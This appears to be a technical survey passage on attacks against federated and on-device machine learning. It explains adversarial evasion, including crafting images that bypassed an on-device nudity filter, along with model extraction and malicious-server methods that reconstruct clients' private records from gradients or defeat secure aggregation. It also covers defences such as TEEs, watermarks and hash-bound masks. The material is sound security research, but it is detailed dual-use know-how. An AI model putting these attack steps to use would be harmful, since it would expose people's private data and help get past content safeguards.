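An attacker with full control of the phone could often read the stored text directly. The difference between the models matters most when the text has been deleted or the attacker can't access it, for example if an app deletes old messages but leaves the trained copy on storage. Deleting that copy after upload is an easy precaution, especially for a hospital that takes part in many rounds.

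### Crafting inputs that fool other devices

A stolen model is also useful for attacking other people's devices. During training, a program computes how the loss changes with the parameters. An attacker who has the parameters can keep them fixed and compute how the loss changes with the input, then adjust the input to make the model wrong. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats the step

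x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇_x L(x; θ)))

where L is the loss for the correct answer, α is a small step size, and Π pulls the result back if it strays too far from the original input. The result is an *adversarial example*, such as a photo that looks unchanged to a person but gets the wrong label. This kind of attack on a finished model is called *evasion*.

Small changes to an input can have a large effect on a model's output because the input has so many parts. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If a model multiplied each by a weight of average size 0.001 and added up the results, changing every number by 0.01 in the worst direction would shift the total by about 1.5. Real networks are more complicated, but they are often close to linear for small changes to the input.

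Models on phones usually can't compute gradients, and many store their weights as small integers to save space, but an attacker can get around both limits by rebuilding an approximate full-precision model. Each stored integer q stands for a weight of roughly s(q − z), and the scale s and offset z are in the same file. Guyomard and colleagues did this with the SafetyCore model, which blurs images containing nudity in Google Messages, and used the rebuilt model to craft images that bypassed the filter. Any phone with the same version of the model should be vulnerable to the same images.

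Federated learning makes it easier for one client to attack another because it gives every client the same model. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) studies these attacks and compares federated training with clients that each train alone. As aggregation makes the clients' models more similar or identical, the attacker knows more about the victim's model and can craft more effective inputs. Sharing a model therefore improves accuracy but reduces robustness.

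In personalised federated learning and local tuning, clients share what they learn but keep some differences between their models. These differences should make an attack less reliable, but probably not enough to rely on as a defence. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on Android apps that identified the public model each app's developer had probably started from and built a similar one. It succeeded against 38 of 53 apps without starting from the victim's exact model. A personalised model is likely to resemble the global model at least as closely as those substitutes resembled the apps' models.

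*Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) considers a different attacker, a client that behaves normally during training and attacks afterwards. More encouragingly, it finds that decentralised training, uneven data and averaging all reduce how well adversarial examples transfer between centrally trained and federated models. This would help against an attacker who had to train a substitute model on its own data, but an attacker who has kept a copy of the deployed global model doesn't need a substitute.

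The most common defence is *adversarial training*, which adds such examples to the training data with their correct labels. Guyomard and colleagues caution that it often makes the model perform worse and does not fully remove the threat. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works and found that adversarial attacks made up about a third of the attack literature, but none of the defence papers addressed them.

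The attacker also has to get the input to the victim's model. Huang and colleagues consider this a serious practical barrier because phone users normally control what their own apps process. That is true of a camera app, but an image filter for a messaging service processes whatever a stranger sends. Sun and colleagues found more than 100 banking and loan apps that use on-device models. In those apps, the attacker may be the person in front of the camera.

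### Encryption, obfuscation and trusted hardware

Encrypted storage stops someone who can only copy files, such as a person who downloads the app package. It does little against the phone's owner, because the app has to be able to decrypt the model on that phone. Obfuscation goes further by scrambling the model's structure or weights in a way that cancels out when the model runs. Huang and colleagues report that one obfuscation tool, DynaMO, reduced the share of extractable weights from 98.76% to 52.52% but used 28.1% more memory. Obfuscation cannot hide everything, because the scrambled parts still have to combine into the original function.

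A TEE allows the phone to decrypt the model in memory that the rest of the phone cannot read. One design, Offline Model Guard, checks the protected area by attestation before it sends the encrypted model there. The main difficulty has been speed. Sun and colleagues found that 54% of machine learning apps used the phone's graphics processor, which a TEE could not easily reach, and concluded that running whole models inside one was not viable. Newer systems bring the accelerator under the TEE's control, while others protect only part of the model. Huang and colleagues collect these figures:

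| System | What the TEE protects | Reported cost or benefit |
|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | A whole language model and its working data | 5.2–28.3% longer wait for the first token, then 1.3–4.9% overhead |
| TensorShield | The parts of the model judged most critical | Up to 25 times faster than earlier TEE systems, after 23 to 85 minutes of hardware profiling |
| NNSplitter | 0.002% of the weights | Accuracy falls to 10% for anyone without them |
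| ArrowCloak | The information needed to undo scrambled weights | Undoing the scrambling takes 40.7% of the running time |

On these numbers, full protection has become practical for at least some models. Partial protection often adds less overhead but relies on the stronger assumption that the exposed part doesn't reveal the rest. The ArrowMatch attack showed that this assumption can fail for language models whose scrambled weights are processed on an ordinary graphics processor. Most private models start from a public one, and training changes the direction of their weight vectors only slightly. If the scrambling merely rescales and reorders those vectors, each still points in almost the same direction as its public counterpart. ArrowMatch compares the directions to find the matching pairs, then recovers the private weights. ArrowCloak, a defence from the same paper, randomises the directions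 as well.

Federated learning could make such matching easier, because a client that received even one early version of the global model unprotected has a closer reference than any public model. An operator who wants to protect the finished model this way would also have to protect the copies sent to clients during training.

These systems also protect models only during prediction, not training. Local training would have to keep the gradients, private examples and changed parameters inside the TEE as well, so the overheads in the table don't apply to it. Huang and colleagues find that phones still lack a widely adopted way to run ordinary models in a TEE without special work by the developer. Even with a perfect TEE, an attacker can collect enough predictions to train an imitation of the model.

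### Watermarks that trace a leak

A watermark helps only after a model has been stolen. *THEMIS* (2025) presents a tool that changes selected parameters of a finished phone model so that it gives unusual answers to secret inputs. If a suspicious app gives the same answers, the owner has evidence that it contains the stolen model. Huang and colleagues report that the tool could mark the models of 327 of 403 Google Play apps, and that the mark worked in over 80% of cases. Accuracy dropped by as much as 12.76% when the tool had no labelled data. A thief can weaken the mark by converting the model to another format or filtering its inputs and outputs.

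A mark that is the same in every copy identifies the model's owner but not the client that leaked it. To trace the leak, the server would have to send each client k a slightly different model, θ(t) + m_k, and record which mark m_k it used. During training, the marks would carry over into the average, but the server could use its record to subtract their mean. The marks would still have to be small, because the clients would compute their gradients at slightly different points.

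Small marks are easier to remove. Two clients who compare their copies can see exactly where they differ, and averaging the copies halves each mark. Tracing a leaked copy identifies the device that received it, but the device's owner may be the victim of malware or theft. Per-client marks also rule out a simple safeguard, in which clients check with one another that the server has sent them all the same model.

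## How altered weights make clients reveal their data

The gradient that a client returns is a sum over all the records it trained on, which gives each record some protection. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) reports that leading attacks by servers that only observed gradients recovered 28% of the images in a batch of 48. A malicious server can recover much more, because the client computes its gradient with whatever weights it receives. The server can choose weights that make some parts of the gradient depend on a single record. The client then trains as usual and returns a correct gradient, from which the server can calculate that record exactly.

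### Dividing one gradient by another

Most of these attacks use a *fully connected* layer, in which every neuron receives every input. For a record x, a neuron with weights w and bias b computes z = w · x + b. The *ReLU* function then outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. A record *activates* the neuron if it makes z positive.

Let δ be the derivative of the loss L with respect to z. Raising a weight slightly changes z in proportion to the matching input, while raising the bias changes z by the same amount as the bias. For an active neuron, the chain rule therefore gives

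∂L/∂w = δ · x and ∂L/∂b = δ

and dividing one by the other gives

x = (∂L/∂w) / (∂L/∂b)

The server receives both gradients, so it can compute x without knowing δ, as long as δ isn't zero. If several records activate the neuron, their gradients add up and the ratio becomes a mixture:

Σ_j δ_j x_j / Σ_j δ_j

Suppose a client holds the records (3, 5) and (1, 1), and both activate neuron A, with δ = 0.2 for (3, 5) and δ = 0.3 for (1, 1). The weight gradients add up to (0.9, 1.3) and the bias gradients to 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives (1.8, 2.6), which is neither record. Suppose also that only (1, 1) activates neuron B, again with δ = 0.3. B's weight gradient is then (0.3, 0.3) and its bias gradient is 0.3. Subtracting these from A's gradients leaves (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2, whose ratio is (3, 5).

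The subtraction works only because (1, 1) has the same δ at both neurons. If δ were 0.15 at neuron B, the result would be about (2.1, 3.3). The server can make δ equal at both neurons for every record by giving A and B the same weights in the next layer, which it also sets.

An unaltered model rarely separates records this neatly. If every neuron had an even chance of responding to each of 100 records, the probability that a given neuron responded to exactly one would be about 10⁻²⁸. The odds are less even in real networks, but an attacker who chooses the weights does not have to rely on chance.

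### Sorting records into bins

Fowl and colleagues give every neuron in a layer the same weights, so that all of them compute the same statistic, such as an image's average brightness. Only the biases differ, which gives each neuron its own brightness threshold. Two neurons with neighbouring thresholds respond to the same images, except for those whose brightness lies between the thresholds. Subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's leaves only the contribution of the images in that *bin*. If the bin contains one image, dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients gives an exact copy of it.

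The server needs to know only roughly how the statistic is distributed, so that it can make all the bins equally likely. Fowl and colleagues got a close estimate of the brightness distribution from 0.1% of ImageNet, a large public collection of photos. The server can also use a random weighted sum of the inputs as the statistic, since its distribution is often close to normal whatever the data.

With k equally likely bins and n independent records, a record is alone in its bin with probability (1 − 1/k)^(n−1). For 128 bins and 64 images, that is 61%. When Fowl and colleagues put such a layer in front of ResNet-18, a common image network, they recovered 42 of 64 images well enough to identify them. In a test on text with 512 bins, the attack recovered 110 of 128 sentences exactly, each 32 tokens long.

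Each bin needs one weight per input, so 128 bins for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels add about 19 million weights. Fowl and colleagues concede that this could raise suspicion. Their smaller version has two bins, one of them very narrow, and is meant to catch a single record. They estimate that it succeeds on about one batch in four, whatever the batch size, if the server adjusts the narrow bin's width to match. If the records are independent, the chance is nearer 37%. In one demonstration, they recovered a photo of a minibus with a readable licence plate from a gradient averaged over 16,384 images.

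### Trap weights and the limit on isolated records

Boenisch and colleagues developed *trap weights* at about the same time. Each neuron has a random arrangement of negative and positive weights, and the attacker makes the positive ones slightly smaller. For most records, the negative terms then outweigh the positive ones and the neuron stays inactive. An unusual record with large values where the weights are positive can still activate it. If only one record activates the neuron, the ratio gives that record.

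This attack needs no information about the distribution of the data, and no extra layer if the network already begins with a fully connected one. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports that the attack recovers roughly half of a batch of 100 with 1,000 neurons. Many image networks begin instead with convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image. The server can set these filters to pass the image through unchanged, but the ReLU functions erase negative values on the way. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this spoils the attack when images are rescaled to an average of zero, as is usual.

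Diana and colleagues later proved a limit on every attack that depends on neurons that only one record activates. Each neuron divides inputs with a flat boundary, so a record surrounded by others can never be alone on one side. If a client holds the numbers 1, 2 and 3, a single threshold can separate 1 or 3 from the rest, but never 2. The attack can therefore recover at most the records at the corners of the batch's *convex hull*, the smallest convex shape that contains all of them. This limit is especially restrictive for tables with few columns.

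Subtracting one neuron's gradient from another's avoids the limit. A neuron that responds to numbers above 1.5 has both 2 and 3 in its gradient, and one that responds to numbers above 2.5 has only 3, so the difference isolates 2. Fowl and colleagues' bins use this principle.

### Searching over several rounds, with a certificate

In *No More Guessing* (2025), Diana and colleagues found a way to place the thresholds without knowing the distribution. The server spreads the thresholds over the possible range and checks the slice between each neighbouring pair. Empty slices give a difference of zero, so the server ignores them in the next round and divides the others further. It repeats this until every remaining slice is narrower than a chosen width ε. This recovered up to 1,024 ImageNet images from a batch in ten rounds.

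The server cannot detect whether a slice contains one record or several, so if two records are closer than ε, it recovers a mixture of them. A person can usually see that a mixed photo is wrong, but a mixed row of ages and incomes may look plausible. On a dataset of house sales, with ε set too large, the search found at most 1,000 true records and about 420 false ones.

*No More Guessing* removes this uncertainty with a test that compares two rounds. The server chooses new random weights for the last layer in every round, which changes each record's δ by a different factor. It also keeps each neuron in the later layers permanently on or off, so it knows how strongly each attacked neuron affects the output and can correct for that effect before subtracting.

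Suppose a slice contains (3, 5) and (1, 1), with δ = 0.2 and 0.3 as before, so that it gives the vector (0.9, 1.3). In the next round their δ values are 0.4 and 0.1. If both records are still in one slice, it gives (1.3, 2.1), which is not a multiple of (0.9, 1.3). If the new thresholds have separated them, the server gets (1.2, 2.0) from one slice and (0.1, 0.1) from the other, and it can rebuild the old vector:

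0.5 · (1.2, 2.0) + 3 · (0.1, 0.1) = (0.9, 1.3)

If the server can rebuild the old vector in this way, then with probability 1 every non-empty new slice contains exactly one record. The proof assumes that the records in the old slice are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. In a table with ten columns, at most ten records can be linearly independent, so the server must first narrow the slices.

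In the main experiment, the server recovered all 2,048 of a client's income records in 11 rounds and confirmed them in the twelfth, with no false records. The older search took 20 rounds even with an ideal ε. Once the server has a record's inputs, it can also calculate the value the model is learning to predict, which here is the person's income.

These results depend on the client using the same full dataset in every round. The experiments also used double-precision arithmetic, which stores about twice as many digits as the single precision common in training. Even so, rounding errors prevented full recovery of a set of smartphone motion records. Phones that train at lower precision would probably leak fewer exact copies.

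### Reaching the image from a deeper layer

If a network begins with convolutional layers, dividing gradients in its first fully connected layer reveals only that layer's input, h, which the earlier layers computed from the image. *ARES* reconstructs the image from h, so the server doesn't need to change the architecture.

The server gives the first convolutional layer random weights and sets the remaining ones to pass their inputs through. It then uses Fowl and colleagues' bins in the fully connected layer to separate the images, which requires only that clients normalise their inputs in the standard way. For each image it treats the earlier layers as roughly linear:

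h ≈ μ(Wx + b)

Here W and b describe the random layer, and μ corrects for the average effect of ReLU. This can leave more unknown pixels than equations. But natural images are compressible, so the server can write x = Ψα, where Ψ is a standard set of wave patterns and most of the coefficients in α are close to zero. It then looks for the α that minimises

‖α‖₁ + ‖h − μWΨα − μb‖₂

The left-hand term favours solutions with few large coefficients, and the right-hand term favours solutions that reproduce h.

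Gong and colleagues measure the result with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). Each extra 10 decibels means the squared error is ten times smaller. For ImageNet, the PSNR averaged 105 decibels in batches of 32, 91 in batches of 64 and 42 in batches of 256. For two collections of medical images, it averaged 38 and 33 decibels in batches of 256.

Fowl and colleagues' method had a PSNR of only 15 to 17 on ImageNet in the same tests, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage because Gong and colleagues placed the bins behind convolutional layers, where ReLU had already erased almost half the signal. With the bins at the front of the network, Fowl and colleagues reported an average PSNR of 76 for 64 images. *ARES* is therefore clearly better when the architecture is fixed, but not necessarily otherwise. An average PSNR can also hide failures, because a few near-perfect copies raise it a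 lot. The test network had only four layers, so the results may not carry over to a large modern one.

### Peeling records off one gradient

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi overcome the convex-hull limit in a single round. Like Shrikanth and colleagues, they subtract each recovered record's share of the gradient and continue with what is left. If the client holds 1, 2 and 3, the server isolates 1 and 3, subtracts their shares, and recovers 2 from the remainder.

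Subtracting a mixture by mistake would spoil every later step, so the server tests each candidate first. It runs the candidate through its own copy of the model with every possible label and compares the resulting bias gradients with the ones it received. If one label produces a match, the candidate is a real record and that label is correct; otherwise, the candidate is a mixture.

Peeling stops when every remaining neuron responds to at least two unknown records. The same problem arises in a family of error-correcting codes that recover lost data from sums of its pieces. In the ideal form of the solution used there, half of the neurons would respond to two records, a sixth to three, and in general a share of 1/(i(i − 1)) to i records. The server adjusts the biases to approximate these shares, either by assuming that the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 or by measuring a batch of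 similar data.

With 1,000 neurons and no data of its own, the server recovered 98% of a batch of 300 ImageNet images and 59% of a batch of 600. But it recovered only 11% of a batch of 300 smartphone motion records, presumably because their values do not fit the assumption. When the server had a batch of similar records to measure, it recovered every motion record, even in batches of 512. These experiments also used double precision.

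An attacker may not need to alter the weights. With ordinary random weights, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 95% of a batch of 128 ImageNet images. Their abstract describes an "honestly trained network", but they tested untrained ones, so the result applies to the start of training. Results also varied widely with the data. Again in batches of 128, the same attack recovered 67% of the small photos in CIFAR-10 but only 2% of the handwritten digits in MNIST.

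The table compares what the attacks require and achieve.

| Attack | What the server must know | What it changes | Rounds | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins | Rough distribution of one statistic | Adds a layer, or alters an existing fully connected one | 1 | 42 of 64 ImageNet images identifiable |
| Trap weights | Nothing about the distribution | Weights of the first layer | 1 | About half of a batch of 100 |
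| Threshold search | How far apart the records are | Weights and biases | 10 | Up to 1,024 ImageNet images |
| Certified search | Upper and lower bounds on the inputs | Weights and biases | 11 | All of 2,048 income records |
| *ARES* | That inputs are normalised and compressible | Weights and biases | 1 | Average PSNR of 42 for 256 ImageNet images |
| Peeling | Nothing, or one similar batch | Mainly biases of the first layer | 1 | 98% of 300 ImageNet images |

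### Clients that take several training steps

All these attacks are easiest under FedSGD. Under FedAvg, each local step changes the weights, which moves the thresholds. A record that was alone in a slice may share it with another record a few steps later, and the client's update sums the changes from all the steps.

Fowl and colleagues adapt the attack to clients that take several local training steps. They replace ReLU with a function that is flat on both sides of the bin, so each record affects only its own bin's gradient and the server does not have to subtract one neuron's gradient from another's. They also scale up the layer so that training shifts the thresholds less. With 64 images split over eight local steps, 70% were still identifiable. However, a client could notice the changed activation function.

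*No More Guessing* reports the most detailed test, in which a client with 1,024 income records took part in 30 rounds. The server recovered 84% of the records when the client took 4 local steps per round, and still recovered 25% when it took 40. The certificate was no longer reliable, since in one setting about 180 of nearly 1,000 supposed records were false. This test and the one by Fowl and colleagues both used a learning rate of 0.0001. A higher rate would move the thresholds faster and probably protect the client better.

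There is less evidence for the other recent attacks. Gong and colleagues estimate the gradient from the total change in the weights, but they tested this only with local batches of eight images. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave FedAvg to future work.

Assuming that clients train for a single step can make the attacks look stronger than they would be in many real federations. But in systems like Google's, the server also sends the training plan, so a malicious server could tell clients to take a single step on all their data. Most of the attack papers do not assume the attacker has this power. A client could partly protect itself by refusing such a plan.

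### What secure aggregation still hides

If every client receives the same altered model and returns one gradient, secure aggregation does little to stop the attack. The weighted sum of the clients' gradients equals the gradient of one large batch containing all their records. Fowl and colleagues note that ten users with 100 records each are equivalent to one user with 1,000. The server recovers the records without learning which client each came from, unless a record's content reveals it.

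An attack's success therefore depends on the total number of records in the round. The peeling attack's 300 images could come from ten clients with 30 each, although Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi did not test the attack with secure aggregation. A round with thousands of phones would exceed the capacity of every method that tries to recover whole batches. The narrow single bin would still work, but it would recover at most one record per round.

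The searches over several rounds also need the same records each time. A group of hospitals that always train on their full datasets could meet this condition even with secure aggregation, but phones could not. Gong and colleagues tested secure aggregation only by sending each client a different altered model, which is a separate way to defeat it.

### Whether clients could notice

Gong and colleagues argue that clients would reject or detect an added layer because the parties usually agree on an architecture in advance, but they give no evidence about how deployed clients behave. Fowl and colleagues consider services that let outside organisations train their own models on other people's devices. In that setting, the attacker designs the architecture from the start, so there is no earlier version to compare it with. The attacker can let the extra layer train normally for any length of time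 and give it malicious weights in a single round. Some models for text and tabular data already contain suitable layers.

A client could also inspect the weights. If all neurons in a layer have the same weights, the weight matrix has rank 1, which is easy to detect and very unusual in a real network. Fowl and colleagues rejected this check because the attacker can randomise a few entries or mix in neurons that do ordinary work. They conclude that a defender cannot stop the attack by analysing the model, but they did not test this experimentally or measure how much such disguises would weaken the attack.

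The published attacks are much less well hidden than that. In *No More Guessing*, every neuron in the attacked layer has identical weights, and all weights in later layers are positive. The paper says that a mixture of signs would also work and look more realistic, but its experiments do not use one. Its version of the older threshold search sets a bias in the last layer to 10³⁰. In *ARES*, most convolutional filters contain a single 1 and are otherwise zero. A short script on the client could detect any of these patterns.

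The peeling attack is harder to recognise because its weights are ordinary random numbers, but its biases are more unusual. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the formula gives many biases between 10 and 30 in size, whereas the biases of an untrained network usually start at zero. A hospital could also notice the sudden change from the previous round's model. But if the server relies on the network's natural random weights, there is no alteration to find.

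Other researchers have designed attacks specifically to avoid detection. *No More Guessing* describes a 2024 attack by Garov and colleagues in which the server uses a separate dataset to train a secret decoder alongside the model it will send. The model amplifies one record's gradient in a concealed form that only the decoder can turn back into data. Checks for repeated weights or extreme values would probably miss such a model, but the attacker needs suitable data to train it.

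A client that inspects its gradient before uploading it may also miss the attack. With Fowl and colleagues' bins, most of the gradient consists of sums over many records, and single records appear only after the server's subtraction, so a search for copies of the client's data may find nothing. The client could instead run a known attack on its own gradient. Fowl and colleagues tried a standard one, which gradually adjusts guessed data until its gradient matches the client's. It struggled even on the altered model, so it would not have alerted the client.

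A more direct check would count how many of the client's records activate each neuron. This would catch trap weights, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi suggest developing defences that stop neurons from responding to only one record. Counting would not be enough against bins, because each neuron may respond to many records and the data leaks through the difference between two neurons.

### Noise added on the device

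Noise that the server adds after aggregation doesn't protect against this attack, because a malicious server can leave it out or read the gradient beforehand. The client has to add noise before uploading. This noise disturbs the division, since a small error in the bias gradient can greatly change the scale of the result. But an image with the wrong scale may still be recognisable. Fowl and colleagues found that private images remained visible with Laplace noise of σ = 0.01.

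Gong and colleagues chose their noise according to a differential privacy budget, ε. At ε = 10, the average PSNR for batches of 32 ImageNet images fell from 105 to about 20. The attacker no longer gets a near-exact copy but may still see what the picture shows. Smaller values of ε protected the images better but significantly reduced the model's accuracy. Neither test used an attack designed for noisy gradients. The noise would probably do more damage to the two attacks that certify their results, because they depend on almost exact equalities, but neither paper tests this.

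With local noise, every client has to add enough to protect itself, so the noise accumulates when the updates are summed. If 6,500 phones each add independent noise of the same size, their sum contains about 81 times as much noise as if a trusted server had added it once.

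## Sending different models to different clients

Most of the attacks in the previous section weaken as more clients join a round, because secure aggregation mixes the target's records with everyone else's. A malicious server can get around this by sending different models to different clients in the same round. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that this *model inconsistency* can reduce the protected sum to a single client's update.

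The security proofs for secure aggregation treat the clients' inputs as fixed, but in federated learning each client computes its input from the model it received. The server can therefore choose models that make the sum reveal information about individual clients. The attack works even if an honest third party adds up the updates and reports only the total, so a better aggregation protocol would not prevent it. The server also doesn't need any clients to collude with it.

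### Silencing every client but one

Pasquini and colleagues call their simpler attack *gradient suppression*. If the server gives a ReLU neuron weights of zero and a negative bias, the neuron is inactive for every record. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the output, so their gradient is zero. If the whole first layer is inactive and no later bias is positive, the later layers are inactive too.

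The attack takes one round:

1. The server picks a target, either at random or by something it recognises, such as an IP address.
2. It sends the target an ordinary model and everyone else a dead one.
3. All clients train as instructed. The target computes an ordinary gradient, and the others compute zeros.
4. Secure aggregation adds up the gradients, and the total is the target's gradient.
5. The server applies gradient inversion to recover the target's data.

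Suppose clients A, B and C take part and C is the target. With the ordinary model, their gradients for one parameter would be 0.1, −0.4 and 0.6. The server could compute only the sum, 0.3, which many other combinations could also produce. With the attack, A and B have gradients of zero. Each pair of clients still shares a random mask, which one adds and the other subtracts. Let the masks be 5 for the pair A and B, 2 for A and C, and 7 for B and C.

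| Client | Gradient | Masks | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +5 + 2 | 7 |
| B | 0 | −5 + 7 | 2 |
| C | 0.6 | −2 − 7 | −8.4 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The individual uploads reveal nothing useful, but their sum is exactly C's gradient. The same is true for every other parameter, and would be true with 10,000 clients instead of three.

Under FedAvg, a dead model stays unchanged no matter how many training steps a client takes. With n equally weighted clients, the server therefore receives an aggregate of n − 1 copies of the dead model and the target's trained model. The server knows the dead model, so it can subtract the copies, leaving the target's model.

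Networks without ReLU are also vulnerable. The server sets the last layer's weights to zero, so that nothing in the earlier layers affects the prediction, and makes the layer before it output zero, so that the last layer's weights have no effect either. Only the last layer's biases keep a gradient, and the server can ignore them. In ResNet-50, a common image network, they make up about 0.004% of the parameters. (The paper prints 4 · 10⁻⁵%, which appears to be the fraction, not the percentage.)

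Pasquini and colleagues show images they reconstructed from two datasets but report no success rate. Isolating the target's gradient hardly needs a success rate, because it is simple algebra. What the server learns from that gradient depends on how well it can invert it, and to make this easier it can send the target a model with bins or trap weights instead of an ordinary one. Under this attack, a phone in a round of thousands is about as exposed as it would be without secure aggregation.

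The attack has two practical weaknesses. First, it exposes only one client per round, so covering n clients takes n attack rounds, although the server can alternate these with honest rounds. Second, the other clients can easily detect it, because a gradient of zero for the whole network almost never occurs in honest training. If they stop participating, too few clients remain for the server to unmask the sum. The target detects nothing unusual and cannot protect itself unless the other clients alert it.

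A more careful server can accept a noisier result. It sends the target an untrained model and the other clients a well-trained one, which gives them small gradients with many zeros. The target's gradient then dominates the sum, and no client's gradient is entirely zero.

### Testing for one record with two parameters

In the *canary-gradient* attack, the server leaves most of the model working and uses only a few parameters to answer a yes-or-no question about the target's data, such as whether a particular photo is in the batch.

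Pasquini and colleagues placed the test in a normalisation layer near the end of the network. For one of its channels, the layer computes

ℓ = γ · x̄ + β

where x̄ is the normalised input and γ and β are trainable parameters. A ReLU follows, so γ and β get a gradient only if ℓ is positive for some record in the batch. The server trains the preceding layers to make ℓ positive for the chosen photo and negative for other images, using a *shadow dataset* of similar images as the negative examples. It sends this model to the target.

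Every other client gets a model in which γ and β are both zero for that channel, so these two parameters never receive a gradient. The rest of the model trains almost normally. Only the target contributes to the entries for γ and β in the sum, so if they are non-zero, the target's batch probably contained the photo.

The experiment used ResNet-20, a small image network, with layer normalisation in place of batch normalisation. Batch normalisation would have made the attack trivial, because clients also report the layer's average inputs. The private images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, and the shadow images from one of the other two, giving six combinations. For each combination, Pasquini and colleagues tried 50 target photos and tested batches with and without the photo.

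The canary always reacted when the target photo was present, so every error was a false alarm, typically caused by images that resembled the photo. Overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and above 96% in the worst case.

The attack would be less reliable for a rare photo than these figures suggest. If half the tests include the photo and the attack never misses it, 99% accuracy means a false alarm in about 2% of batches without it. If one client in 1,000 has the photo, a server that tests all of them would get about 20 false alarms for each correct detection. The attack is much better suited to confirming a suspicion about a particular person than to searching all clients for the photo.

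The canary also still worked after several local training steps. With batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy under FedAvg was around 97% in the worst case, and a lower learning rate improved it. The server usually sets the learning rate, so it can choose one that preserves the canary.

This attack is far harder to notice than gradient suppression because it affects only two of about 270,000 parameters, and honest gradients contain more and more zeros as training proceeds. The server can also plant several canaries in one model, or test several clients at once by giving each its own pair of parameters.

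### Separating a hundred clients at once

*LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses model inconsistency to attack every client in a round at once. The server adds a convolutional layer and a fully connected layer to the model and sends each client different convolutional filters. In simplified form, the first client's filters pass its images through the first channel and output zero in the others, the second client's filters use only the second channel, and so on.

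A weight whose input is zero gets no gradient, so only the first client contributes a gradient for the weights attached to the first channel. Adding up the updates does not mix these gradients, because each client's occupy different positions in the vector. The server then recovers each client's images separately, using bins like those of Fowl and colleagues, and knows which client they belong to.

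The attack recovered 5,290 of 6,400 CIFAR-100 images (82.7%) in a single FedAvg round with 100 clients, each training on 64 images. Across three image datasets, it recovered 76% to 86% of the images, while earlier methods recovered less than 1% in the same setting. The attack requires a conspicuous change to the model's architecture, which has to grow with the number of clients.

### Binding the masks to the model

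Noise does not fully solve the problem. In some systems, each client adds a small share of noise so that the combined noise provides differential privacy. Silenced clients still add their shares, so the target's update can be as noisy as the full sum would have been. But the server now knows whose update it is, and any clients the server controls can leave out their noise.

Pasquini and colleagues therefore propose making aggregation fail unless all clients have received the same model. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) includes this defence in a secure aggregation system for many rounds of training. The defence relies on a *hash*, a file's short fingerprint, which changes unpredictably if any part of the file changes.

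Normally, two clients with a shared secret s feed it into a pseudorandom generator (PRG), which expands it into a mask as long as the update. In Flamingo, each client first appends the hash of the model it received:

mask = PRG(s ‖ H(θ))

If both clients have the same θ, they compute the same mask and it cancels. If their models differ, so do their masks.

Suppose there are two clients, A and B, and the model has a single parameter. Secure aggregation uses whole numbers that wrap around at a limit, here 100, so −27 becomes 73. The ordinary model gives a mask of 57, and a dead model gives a mask of 8. A adds its mask and B subtracts its own.

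| | A's upload | B's upload | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have the ordinary model | 12 + 57 = 69 | 30 − 57 → 73 | 142 → 42, which is 12 + 30 |
| A has the dead model | 0 + 8 = 8 | 30 − 57 → 73 | 81, while B's update is 30 |

In the second case, the server would need the difference between the masks to recover B's update. It can compute both hashes because it chose both models, but it does not know s. As far as it can tell, B's update could still be any number from 0 to 99.

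In a large round, each client shares masks with only some of the others. Ma and colleagues choose which clients share masks so that, with very high probability, the honest clients who stay online form one connected network. If the server splits these clients into two groups and sends each a different model, at least one pair that shares a mask is split between the groups. That pair's masks do not cancel, so the server cannot read the sum.

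Ma and colleagues describe the defence as free of any overhead. It adds no messages or rounds of communication, but each client has to hash the model. For a model of a few megabytes, such as Gboard's next-word predictor, hashing should take a phone well under a second.

The larger problem is that models can differ by accident. A single phone with a damaged or outdated copy can make the whole sum unreadable. The clients also don't find out that the models differed, because only the server sees the result. A server that tries the attack loses a round of training, but the clients have no evidence of the attempt.

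The hash should also cover the training plan. Otherwise, the server could send everyone the same parameters but tell all clients except the target to use a learning rate of zero. Under FedAvg, those clients would return the model unchanged, and the server could isolate the target's update as before.

### Comparing hashes directly

Clients could instead tell each other which model they received. In Pasquini and colleagues' version, each client signs the hash of its model and sends it to the others, and they all abort if any hash differs. Signatures are needed because clients usually communicate only through the server, which could replace unsigned hashes. Clients must also know each other's public keys in advance, or the server could invent clients and their messages. Most secure aggregation protocols already assume this.

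With a 32-byte hash and a 64-byte signature per client, each client in a round of 1,000 would receive only about 96 kilobytes. The extra round of communication matters more, since phones may disconnect before it finishes. Some protocols could combine it with the messages clients already exchange to set up the masks. Flamingo doesn't repeat that setup in every round, so it would usually need an additional step.

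*RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025) sends the check through a small group of intermediate servers, which might belong to cloud companies. Clients use message authentication codes, checksums that depend on a secret key. The scheme detects inconsistent models if at least one intermediate server and two clients are honest. It needs extra communication and, more importantly, an independent organisation to run a server. Of the six masking protocols the paper compares, only RLSA-PFL and Flamingo detect model inconsistency.

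Some newer protocols do not use masks between pairs of clients, so they have nothing to bind the hash to. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these protocols and suggests that clients send their hashes to the small committee of clients that helps decrypt the sum. The committee would exclude every client whose hash differs from the majority's. It would therefore exclude the target of a gradient suppression attack, and a phone with a damaged model would no longer spoil the round. But the paper only sketches this check, and its security proof for the rest of the protocol assumes an honest-but-curious server, which would not send inconsistent models.

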